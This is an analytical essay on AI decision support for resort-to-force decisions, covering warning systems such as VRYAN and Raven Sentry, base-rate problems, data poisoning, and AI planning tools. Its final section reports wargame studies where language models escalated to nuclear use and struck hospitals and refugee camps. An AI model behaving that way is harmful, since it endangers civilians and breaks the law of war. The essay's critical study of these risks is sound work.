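# AI decision support in decisions to use military force, conventional and nuclear

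## How states decide to use force and where AI enters

AI decision support for the use of military force means software that gives leaders warnings, forecasts or recommendations while they consider whether to begin, join or escalate armed hostilities. Scholars call that choice the resort to force. It comes before the choice of targets and weapons, the focus of most public discussion of military AI, and a different body of law applies to it. *Jus ad bellum*, the law and ethics of when a state may use force, centres on the United Nations Charter, which prohibits force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. *Jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties then fight. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of articles on the resort to force, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe a change of focus "from AI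 on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the term covers so many different systems that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. They adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI as an engineered system that pursues objectives set by people, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and learns from data.

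### The chain of decision

A government that goes to war usually passes through eight steps, though a crisis can squeeze several of them into one meeting, and planners often draft options long before any warning arrives. In Britain, a parliamentary state, and the United States, a presidential one, the main actors are these:

| Step | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Intelligence agencies, Defence Intelligence | 18 intelligence organisations, military warning centres |
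| Assessment | Joint Intelligence Committee | Agency analysts, Director of National Intelligence |
| Options | Chief of the Defence Staff and military planners | Regional commands, Joint Staff, defence secretary |
| Legal advice | Attorney General | Justice Department, White House and Pentagon lawyers |
| Political decision | Prime minister and cabinet | President, with the National Security Council |
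| Authorisation | Government, sometimes after a Commons vote | President, with or without Congress |
| Execution | Chief of the Defence Staff and operational headquarters | Defence secretary and the regional commander |
| Public justification | Statement to Parliament | Report to Congress, presidential address |

A British prime minister can deploy forces without a vote in Parliament, because the power to do so belongs to the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers have inherited from the monarch. In 2019 a Commons committee concluded that the power should stay there, but it also found a clear expectation since the Iraq vote of 2003 that governments would seek approval where possible. On 29 August 2013 MPs rejected intervention in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and David Cameron accepted the result. The Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war* calls him the first prime minister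 since 1782 to lose a vote on military action. But in April 2018 Theresa May struck Syrian chemical weapons facilities without asking the Commons, as the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* records. Before the air strikes on Yemen in January 2024, Rishi Sunak called a cabinet meeting and briefed the Labour leader, the shadow defence secretary and the Speaker, but his consultations went no further, The Independent reported.

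The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 illustrates the American process. The administration consulted some congressional leaders before the strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and Israeli Military Operations Against Iran*. Donald Trump wrote to Congress on 2 March, meeting the 48-hour deadline in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. His letter started a 60-day limit on operations without a declaration of war, according to ABC News (2026).

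At this point the executive applies its own legal test. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel asks whether an operation serves important national interests and whether its likely nature, scope and duration fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense. Neither Congress nor the courts have endorsed the test, according to Just Security, an online law journal. Nearly half the members of Congress voted to make Trump seek authorisation for the Iran war, which was not enough. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the courts to stay out of the dispute, as they generally have for decades (*Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War*).

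Little information about a decision to use force reaches the public. Defense One (2026) compared Trump's letter with the one Bill Clinton sent in March 1999 about the air campaign against Yugoslavia and found mostly the same words and phrases. The law requires a president to report the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration of the hostilities, plus whatever else Congress requests (Congressional Research Service, June 2025). A president could meet those requirements without mentioning that software had sorted the intelligence. Evidence of what AI contributed to a decision would have to come from documents produced earlier in the process, which are secret.

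### Four systems

The people in the table belong to institutions with different jobs and different ideas of a good decision. The starting point for sorting them is *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) by Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at the European New School of Digital Studies. Sienknecht argues that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility, so we have to look for responsible people in the structures around it. Sienknecht places AI within the political, military and economic systems.

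That list leaves out law, which also belongs in the chain. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) includes legal advisers among those who usually take part in a decision to go to war, alongside military personnel, intelligence analysts and the institutions of democratic control. Adding law makes four systems. The political system consists of leaders, cabinets and legislatures. The military system includes the intelligence services, although some of them are civilian. The legal system consists of government lawyers and courts, and the economic system includes the firms that build AI and sell it to the state. These firms have no vote on going to war, but their products may shape what everyone else in the chain reads.

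### Advice and delegation

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI can enter this chain. The first is decision support, in which a system gives people information, forecasts or recommendations but does not itself act. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s, as Wood and colleagues recount; the early ones followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand, whereas developers now train many of them on data. The second is automated self-defence, in which a government authorises a system in advance to detect and respond to an attack with no further human decision. The response might be a counter-strike in cyberspace, or a manoeuvre by an underwater drone that the other side takes for an attack. Erskine and Miller cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which drones escalate towards war partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot as a signal, which a human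 captain would probably have understood.

Specialists describe a person's role as in, on or out of the loop. With a human *in* the loop, no action happens until a person takes or approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it if there is time. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. Decision support keeps a human in the loop by design, and automated self-defence removes the requirement to have one there while the authorisation lasts.

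The phrase "in the loop" specifies only who must act before force begins. A president who approves a strike mainly because of a machine's forecast is still in the loop. People tend to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

### How a model arrives at an output

A predictive model is trained on past cases. Suppose an intelligence service holds ten years of weekly records for a disputed border, covering vehicles near the crossing, fuel deliveries, radio traffic, cancelled leave, and whether an attack followed. Training software gives each quantity a numerical weight, compares the resulting prediction with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Given this week's figures, the finished model returns a score, say 0.3, which its users may read as a 30 per cent chance of attack.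 Someone must then choose what score triggers an alarm. The model relies on correlations, so the score may rise even if the neighbouring army cancelled leave for an election. Larger models pass the figures through many layers of weights, which makes it hard even for their developers to trace why a particular score came out.

Past wars provide poor training data for models meant to inform decisions to go to war. Müller and colleagues point out that history offers few such decisions to learn from, that each typically involves a new enemy, and that old data may not suit the new case. A targeting model can learn from thousands of strikes in a single campaign, but that campaign provides only one example of a decision to start it. A model's assessment is also hard to check afterwards. If a government strikes first because a model classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can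 observe whether the attack would have come.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, splits text into fragments called tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on enormous quantities of writing. Erskine and Miller conclude that such models "always make things up" and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. This is a fair description of the mechanism, though a little dramatic. Developers also train models on feedback that rewards correct answers and connect them to collections of documents. Both measures improve accuracy, but a model can still produce a wrong paragraph about an adversary's intentions that reads as smoothly as a correct one.

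### Three levels of work

Müller and colleagues sort AI's possible contributions into three levels, based on which staff would otherwise do the work. At the lowest level, software does the work of junior staff, detecting objects such as enemy vehicles in a satellite image. At the middle level, it does the work of trained analysts, looking for patterns in an enemy's movements or communications. At the highest level, it does the work of senior analysts, using a broad range of data to propose probable scenarios and perhaps courses of action, the options that planners put before a commander or a political leader.

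Products exist at each level. Image-recognition models identify tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. MetaConstellation, a platform from the data firm Palantir, combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Wood and colleagues, who describe the platform, caution that journalists tend to repeat Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny. For the highest level, Scale AI, another American firm, advertises Defense Llama, its adaptation of Meta's Llama 3 language model, for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities.

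In the decision chain, detection and pattern-finding support warning and assessment, while generating scenarios and courses of action helps draft options. The levels also feed one another. If an image model mistakes engineering vehicles for bridge-layers, a pattern model may wrongly detect preparations for a river crossing, and a language model may then draft responses to an invasion that nobody had planned. The minister would then be reading options based on an error made two steps earlier.

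Three groups of people are involved with any AI decision-support system. Developers, such as software engineers and data scientists, build it. Integrators, who include project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people interact with machines, fit it into an organisation's procedures. Users, here political leaders, senior officers and their advisers, act on its output. The same profession can appear in more than one group. For example, one lawyer may check that the system is developed legally and another that it is used legally. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) chose these terms in the preprint of *Integrators at War*, instead of the "providers" and "deployers" of the European Union's AI Act, to draw attention to the people involved.

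Integrators are the least familiar of the three, but an episode that didn't involve AI shows why they are needed. In 2025 senior American officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen on Signal, a publicly available messaging app, and accidentally added a journalist to the group because one official's phone had stored a wrong number. The encryption worked, and Müller and colleagues treat the affair as a case of people using an off-the-shelf tool without an integrator to ask whether it suited the job.

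### What is documented and what is predicted

Militaries worldwide already use AI in intelligence gathering, surveillance, targeting, logistics and decision support, according to *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025). Some reported tests of AI come closer to the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller mention the consultancy Rhombus Power, which has reportedly tried to anticipate adversaries' acts of aggression, and contractors who worked with American special forces on predicting Taliban attacks.

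In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller wrote that AI had a "limited and indirect" effect on decisions to start wars but would soon have a direct one. By 2026 they were calling direct contributions "imminent and inevitable", though the same article says the proposal "remains speculative". In June 2026 a British International Studies Association (BISA) roundtable, *Computer Says "War"?*, still presented direct influence as a scenario. The idea comes from a research project that Erskine leads with a grant from Australia's Department of Defence.

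Erskine and Miller give three reasons for their forecast. AI already supports decisions in criminal justice, medical diagnosis and aviation; states feel they must match their adversaries; and technology companies now sell models to defence and intelligence agencies with explicit promises of better decisions. The comparison with other fields is the weakest reason. A diagnostic model can learn from many patients with confirmed diagnoses, but no comparable data exists for wars. This objection applies less to language models, which can produce a plausible memo without an archive of past wars. Rivalry between states and marketing by companies are better reasons to expect that armed forces will buy such tools, but a ministry can buy a tool without its output reaching the cabinet.

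The word "inevitable" is therefore stronger than the argument supports. Direct and indirect influence are also hard to separate. If software selects the images that analysts examine, and their assessment then persuades a prime minister, AI has affected the decision even if none of the decision-makers used it themselves. The thesis largely describes current practice in detection and pattern-finding, but it is still a forecast for scenarios and recommended courses of action. Secrecy makes that forecast hard to test, since a cabinet that had relied on such advice would have little reason to disclose it.

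How much AI advice could influence a decision to use force depends partly on the weapon. Erskine and Miller note that in the United States only the president has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, which is one of the ways that decision differs from a conventional one.

| | Conventional force | Nuclear force |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually days to months; hours in a sudden crisis | Minutes if missiles seem to be on their way; longer for a first strike |
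| People involved | Leaders, ministers, commanders, lawyers, sometimes a legislature | A very small group; in the United States one person can give the order |
| Reversibility | Leaders can halt or withdraw forces, though not undo the deaths | Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch |
| Secrecy | Secret planning, then a public justification | Secret plans and procedures, with little chance of debate before use |

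## Warning and intelligence: how data becomes a threat estimate

A leader cannot personally check whether a neighbouring country is about to attack. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an essay that the CIA published under a pen name, describes how policymakers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service that can recruit sources, photograph missile sites and intercept messages. When the service uses AI, it in turn delegates part of both tasks to software.

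### From sensor to written assessment

In the disputed border example, collection comes first. Satellites photograph the roads, receivers pick up radio traffic, agents send reports, and staff gather news, social media posts and commercial records. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a chapter from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that information used to be hard to get and easy to process, and that the reverse is now true. So software is mainly used to choose which place a satellite photographs next and which of a million posts a person reads. The risk is that it keeps pointing sensors at the places where earlier attacks began. A road that no sensor covers produces no data, and a model may treat the missing data as a sign of calm.

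Detection identifies objects and events in this raw material. An image model marks 40 fuel trucks in a photograph, which an interpreter used to do by eye, and a speech model transcribes an intercepted call. These models fail on things their training data lacked, such as a new type of vehicle or a familiar one under snow, and they may count an inflatable decoy as a tank.

The service then has to combine its sources, a step that intelligence staff call fusion. Software now matches reports by time, place and identity, which analysts once did by comparing files. The typical error is double counting. If five news sites copy one villager's post about a convoy, careless matching produces a record of five convoys, or of one convoy with five apparently independent witnesses.

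The software uses the combined record to compute an anomaly score, which measures how far this week departs from an ordinary one. A simple version takes this week's count of trucks, subtracts the normal count for the season and divides by the usual variation. With 40 trucks where 20 is normal, and a usual variation of 5, the score is 4. The calculation replaces the judgment of a watch officer who knew what the border normally looked like. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean a threat, since a flood-relief convoy would score just as high. An enemy could also build up a large force undetected by adding two trucks a week, because the software's normal count would gradually rise.

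A forecasting model converts the score, along with other facts such as the state of negotiations, into a probability that an attack will come within a stated period. This forecast is an alternative to the judgement of an experienced analyst. The probability depends on how the developers defined an attack, including whether a cross-border raid counts, and on how common attacks were in the training data.

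The last step is writing the assessment that ministers read, which a language model can now draft. The draft may offer a causal explanation for a number that came from a correlation. It may also change "9 per cent" to "a real possibility" and leave out the sentence about the flood, and a minister would have no way of knowing that the sentence was missing.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good warning system gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an attack comes in one week in 1,000, and a system detects 95 per cent of attacks but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of weeks without an attack. Over 100,000 weeks there will be 100 attacks, and the system will catch 95 of them. In the other 99,900 weeks it will raise 999 false alarms. Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 will be real, or about 8.7 per cent.

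Bayes' rule gives the answer for any such figures. Write A for an attack, W for a warning, and P(A | W) for the probability of an attack given a warning:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

= (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

Odds make it easier to see what a second alarm adds. Before any alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. An alarm is 95 times likelier in a week with an attack than in a week without one, so it multiplies the odds by 95, giving 95 to 999. If a second, fully independent system of the same quality also raises an alarm, it multiplies the odds by 95 again, giving 9,025 to 999, a probability of about 90 per cent. The second multiplication is valid only if the systems are independent. Two systems that share satellites or training data may make the same mistake, and then the second alarm adds little.

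The starting rate matters just as much. In a crisis so tense that attacks occur in one week out of 20, a single alarm from the same system would be right about 83 per cent of the time. Someone therefore has to judge, independently of the alarm, how dangerous the situation was before it sounded.

An 8.7 per cent probability of attack is still high enough to justify some precautions. If moving aircraft out of their hangars causes a loss of one unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units in an attack, the move is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds one in 20, or 5 per cent. A pre-emptive strike would cause far greater losses, and those losses are certain, so it would need a much higher probability even before considering whether it was legal. Moving the aircraft also carries a risk, because the neighbour's warning system may detect the movement.

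### VRYAN, Raven Sentry and Rhombus Power

The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, developed a computer program to warn of war and introduced it in 1979, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The program was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The details come from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that American officials partly declassified in 2015.

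VRYAN processed about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves. The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its experts considered 60 percent safe, 70 percent comfortable and 40 percent the danger line. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent.

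VRYAN measured relative strength and could not detect an attack. The KGB's analysts linked this measure to war by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Data on currency reserves, however plentiful, could not test that assumption. The program nevertheless made a political fear look like a measurement, and the board suspected that this appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. It is unclear how much VRYAN influenced the leadership, and the board found no evidence of contingency plans based on VRYAN's assessments.

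Nobody could have measured VRYAN's accuracy either, because the United States did not attack, which would be expected whether the program was excellent or worthless.

American analysts also misjudged the same period, without using a computer model. They wrote in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and the board concluded that the assessments given to the president had understated the risk. The board wanted estimates to present each major interpretation with two weights, one for its probability and one for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. A warning system that returns a single risk score provides, at best, only the probability.

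Raven Sentry, which American officers began developing in Afghanistan in October 2019, had an easier job. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* relays the account that Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the project, gave in the US Army War College's journal. NATO was reducing its troops and had fewer people for intelligence work. With help from Silicon Valley, Spahr's team trained a neural network on three declassified databases of past attacks to estimate the risk to district and provincial centres and the likely casualties. The system monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data, as well as news, social media and weather reports.

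Insurgents occasionally attacked the same places as in the 1980s, in the same season and with the same weapons. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, there was no rain, and the moon was below 30 per cent brightness. The system usually raised a warning only when several anomalies coincided, such as a political gathering and movement along a known infiltration route. Analysts then used the warning to direct spy satellites and other classified collection more precisely, so a false alarm at that point wasted some satellite time.

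By October 2020, according to Spahr, Raven Sentry was 70 per cent accurate, about as good as human analysts and much faster. This is the developer's own figure, and it could mean either the share of warnings that were followed by an attack or the share of attacks that the system caught. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can apply Bayes' rule to it. The Taliban also attacked often, which makes any alarm more likely to be right even if the detector is no better. If attacks come in one week in five, an alarm from the detector in the worked example is right 96 per cent of the time. Raven Sentry is therefore decent evidence that software can help to anticipate the next attack in a long war, but weak evidence about whether it can help to anticipate the first attack of a new one.

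Rhombus Power, an American firm, claims to have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023), its chief executive, Anshu Roy, says the firm processed years of data, down to local business transactions, and warned of the invasion months ahead. An Associated Press photo caption in BTA's *Intelligence Embracing AI* gives the claimed lead time as four months and the certainty as 80 per cent.

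No independent test of that forecast seems to be public. An outsider would need every forecast that Rhombus made at around 80 per cent, to check whether about four in five came true, and would want to know how many other invasions the firm expected. There may also be less evidence about such tools than there appears to be. Erskine and Miller cite Rhombus and the Taliban project, Raven Sentry, as two separate tests of AI prediction, but in Gradient Consulting's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* a consultant to Rhombus says the firm also built Raven Sentry.

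Governments had better evidence about Ukraine than a percentage from a software company. The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026), drawing on more than 100 interviews, recounts how American and British intelligence uncovered Vladimir Putin's plans to invade and how most of Europe, including Ukraine's president, dismissed the warnings. A software company's estimate probably would not have persuaded them either.

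Once a war has started, successful predictions of it are easy to find. Conflict Forecast, an academic project, detected a surge in Russian media discussion of military activity in April 2023. After the Wagner mutiny two months later, the Cambridge Faculty of Economics (2023) wrote that the surge might have signalled it. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots when the United States and Israel would strike Iran. Grok's answer was 28 February, the correct date (Çıtak, 2026, *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran*). ChatGPT's was 3 March, Gemini's was 4 to 6 March, and Claude's was 7 or 8 March. Together, the four answers covered seven of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March, so it was not remarkable that one of them was correct. The questioner had also repeatedly pushed each model to narrow its answer, according to Dhanam's *AI for war forecast*.

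### Why war is hard to predict from data

The shortage of past wars makes testing as difficult as training. For half the alarms in the worked example to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.095 per cent, or one false alarm in some 20 years of quiet weeks. They couldn't be sure they had succeeded even after ten years without a false alarm, because a system with three times the target rate would produce the same record more than one time in five. They could pool data from many borders to get a larger sample, but they would have to assume that the warning signs of an attack are similar in the Himalayas and the Caucasus.

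Unlike the weather, an adversary who knows which signs the system looks for can hide them before a real attack and stage them in quiet weeks. If this lowers the detection rate in the example from 95 to 60 per cent and raises the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent, only 1.2 per cent of alarms will be correct. Exercises are especially hard to interpret because troops rehearsing an attack do much of what troops preparing one do. The advisory board believed that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike under cover of a routine exercise. Spahr expects enemies to learn to trick AI systems, much as Iraqi insurgents learned to burn tyres to degrade the optics of American aircraft.

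Data poisoning corrupts the data used to train a model. Suppose a government sends fuel trains to the border every March for three years, lets people photograph them, and then brings them home. A model trained on data from those years would learn to treat the trains as routine, so it could fail to warn of an attack when they supply an invasion in the fourth year. Fabricated photographs might have the same effect without any trains being moved. Systems that learn from open sources are the most exposed, because anyone can post to social media. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

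A planted record is also hard to remove. Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, transform training data into statistical weights and do not store it as separate records. An agency that discovers a false report can delete it from a filing system, but developers may have to retrain a finished model to remove the report's influence. Prevention looks easier. In Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Ashley Deeks advises Australia's defence department to write contracts that give it good visibility into suppliers' data sets and training processes. She also recommends stronger security against hacking. The need is clear from a recent attack on an unclassified system that CIA analysts use to examine open-source intelligence, reported in the Bureau of AI's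 *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026). Officials reportedly said that classified systems were unaffected.

When people act on a warning, even a purely defensive response can hide what the enemy would have done, just as a first strike does. If the service warns of an attack, the army reinforces the border, and the neighbour calls the attack off in response, the database will record an alarm followed by a quiet week. Unless someone corrects the entry, a successful warning will mislead the model in the next round of training by teaching it that this pattern is harmless. Nobody can correct the entry with confidence without knowing what the neighbour intended. The same problem affects Raven Sentry's 70 per cent figure, because its warnings also allowed forces to take measures before an attack came.

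### Language models in intelligence analysis

The newest tools work on the written assessment, the last step in the process. In 2024 American and Australian agencies were still cautious about deploying them, with good reason according to SCSP and ASPI's *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by an American and an Australian think tank. The CIA has since become much bolder. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and described the report as written with no human involvement. Neither outlet said what the report was about, who read it or whether it turned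 out to be right. A few months later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach, according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026).

Ellis promised that the planned AI "coworkers" would not do the analysts' thinking, but he also said they would "help draft key judgments". These statements are in tension, because key judgments are the conclusions of an assessment and often the only part that a busy minister reads. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's own journal, Pfaff (2026) worries that a model shapes the answer before the analyst has weighed any evidence if it proposes how to frame the question or which hypotheses to consider. Pfaff warns that such models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses and may push analysts towards the most common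 interpretation, whereas professional standards require analysts to look for dissent. She proposes that analysts mark what AI contributed to a product and describe the prompts they used.

Few public tests of these tools on intelligence work exist, and they quickly go out of date. Academics writing in Lawfare tried GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on analysts' tasks and found it useful for some and inaccurate on others. Newer models are far more capable, but FutureSearch's *Measuring AI self awareness* found that forecasting agents based on three leading models of early 2026 rarely reasoned explicitly about why they might be wrong. The best agent in the study did so regularly, but the company doesn't know whether this caused its better forecasts. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit lists as an open research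 question how to verify that a model's summaries are objective and traceable to their sources. The CIA may have answers in its classified files, but on the public evidence, these tools have been deployed faster than they have been tested.

In 2024, Sarah Logan, a political scientist who used to work in intelligence analysis for the Australian government, made a different case against relying on language models, based on the data they learn from. In the Australian National University's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*, she argued that the models worsen two weaknesses inherent in intelligence analysis, information scarcity and epistemic scarcity. Roughly, information scarcity is a shortage of data, and epistemic scarcity is a shortage of what analysts can reliably know from the data they have.

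Logan argues, in a summary of her work on information scarcity in Erskine's report, that private firms dominate the collection of data for language models and have little commercial reason to cooperate with intelligence agencies. The agencies therefore struggle to get enough data to build their own models. If they buy from a vendor instead, they cannot easily check whether the data are credible or whether an outsider has interfered with them. Logan adds that authoritarian states have an advantage because private companies are more likely to comply when such a state wants their data.

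Part of this argument is now out of date, because firms evidently do have reasons to cooperate. In November 2024 the AI developer Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies, Erskine and Miller note, and its competitors made similar arrangements. Just Security also describes the government, including the military, buying detailed records of people's movements and communications from commercial brokers. But access to a model does not include access to the text it learned from, so Logan's point about checking that text still holds.

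American rules may even reinforce it. Feldman explains that under interim guidance the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in November 2024, an agency that merely acquires a commercial model has not "collected" its training data. If the agency fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on intelligence data that the rules cover, it has to follow all the rules on storing and searching such data. Buying a model off the shelf is thus legally simpler than adapting one, although an agency knows least about the training data of a model it hasn't adapted.

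In her discussion of epistemic scarcity, Logan argues that even an agency with enough data to train its own model would take much of it from the internet, where English dominates. She thinks this limits how truthful the model's judgements can be. *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the United Service Institution of India, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that agencies relied on English sources before language models because foreign-language monitoring depended on scarce specialists or poor machine translation, and that the models remove this constraint.

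Both can be right, because they describe different stages. A current model can translate a Pashto intercept or a Russian local newspaper, and an agency can connect it to its own secret reports so that it answers from those documents. But how the model interprets what it reads, including what a phrase implies or how a government usually behaves under pressure, still comes from training. *Language Machines* (2026), a book review in the CIA's journal, discusses the claim that language models embed cultural assumptions at scale. The reviewer thinks such bias is far harder to spot than the kind analysts already know to look for in themselves. If most of the training text about a country's leaders was written by foreigners in English, a model may translate a speech accurately and still interpret it as a foreign columnist would.

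Better translation also can't reveal what leaders keep secret. Leaders planning a surprise attack try to keep their deliberations off the internet entirely. The authoritarian states that Logan says have an advantage in data face the same gap when they try to read their opponents. She recommends that agencies discuss the accuracy of AI tools across the intelligence sector and set up a testing ground to inform their purchases. One useful trial there would be to give a model the same intercepts in the original language and in English, then have specialists on the country grade both assessments without knowing which was which.

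## Military planning: how AI drafts options and what it recommends in simulated crises

Once a government believes a threat is real, it asks its military planners for courses of action. Drafting these by hand is slow because, for each option, the staff must work out which units move, what supplies they need, how the enemy might respond and what would follow from that response. Planning software does parts of this work, increasingly with language models.

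### From an objective to a short list

Suppose that an army is gathering across a disputed border. The planning staff first enter an objective, such as holding a border town for 30 days, and constraints, such as using at most two brigades and not calling up reservists. The wording of the objective matters because the software searches for options that meet it, so "keep the town" and "avoid a war without losing the town" will produce different lists.

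A language model then drafts candidate options from the objective, the intelligence assessment and the army's manuals. It might produce 50 in a few minutes, while a tired staff might produce three. COA-GPT, a 2024 research system, generates courses of action and responds to a commander's comments, according to Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). Another program can delete any option that breaks a constraint, for example by using a third brigade.

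Next, the tool simulates each remaining option against the neighbour, perhaps thousands of times, varying the weather, the losses and the neighbour's responses. If the town holds in 7,300 of 10,000 runs, the tool reports a 73 per cent chance of success.

To rank the options, the tool scores each one on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better. The first set of weights gives 60 per cent to holding the town and 20 per cent to each of the other criteria. The second set moves 10 percentage points from holding the town to avoiding a wider war.

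| Option | Holds the town | Limits losses | Avoids a wider war | Total, first weights | Total, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the neighbour's fuel depots | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Reinforce the town | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Hold back and negotiate | 4 | 9 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

That small change moves the strike from first place to last, although the situation at the border is the same. How much risk of war to accept for the town is a political judgement, but an engineer or a staff officer may have made it months before the crisis by setting the weights.

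If an AI system drafts 50 options, the commander might see only three, each with a map, a score and a paragraph about risks. Unless the designers chose to display the weights used in scoring, the commander also can't see how easily different weights could have ranked one of those three, such as a strike, last.

### What armed forces have bought

Thunderforge is the American tool that most resembles this description. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded the contract in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and the defence company Anduril. According to Drinkall, the prototype is meant to process large volumes of operational data, draft plans and orders, and run automated wargames of the options, with a human in the loop. The unit planned to deploy it first at the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, then at all the others. Scale AI has also offered Defense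 Llama, a planning model that runs on its Donovan platform, since November 2024.

Drinkall's list of American projects ends in July 2025, when the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop systems for planning and other tasks. He only infers that two Palantir products on the list involve language models. The list is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of whether officers rely on what they were given. It is unclear whether either of Thunderforge's first two commands now uses it for real plans. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues describe language models as "entering defense and national-security workflows", which is a much weaker claim than saying that commanders use them to plan wars.

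Less is known about other states. Britain has tried a training platform from the firm Hadean and an intelligence tool from Adarga, according to Drinkall, but neither drafts war plans. He also notes that China has made AI in military planning a national priority, but his source dates from 2019, and this doesn't show that China has built a planning tool.

### Crises played over many turns

Researchers outside government can't test classified tools, so they put commercial language models into simulated crises. In an early experiment, released in January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models act for eight invented nations and scored how far each escalated over time. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. These models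 are now several generations old, but researchers still use the experiment's design.

Drinkall adapted that design to study how models choose targets in a war already under way. He ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model acted for six anonymous nations in a 14-turn air conflict, choosing three actions per nation each turn from a list of 30. The scenario took place in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

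Llama ordered at least one strike on a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in two-thirds of its simulations. GPT-4o did so in about one-third and Gemini in one-sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, although only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. The region made little difference to these figures.

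Six nations taking three actions over 14 turns make 252 actions, so even Llama aimed only about 1.4 per cent of them at civilian targets. That is still alarming, because deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. The strikes also became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths expected from a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He acknowledges that half the actions on the list were military strikes, which may have encouraged aggression.

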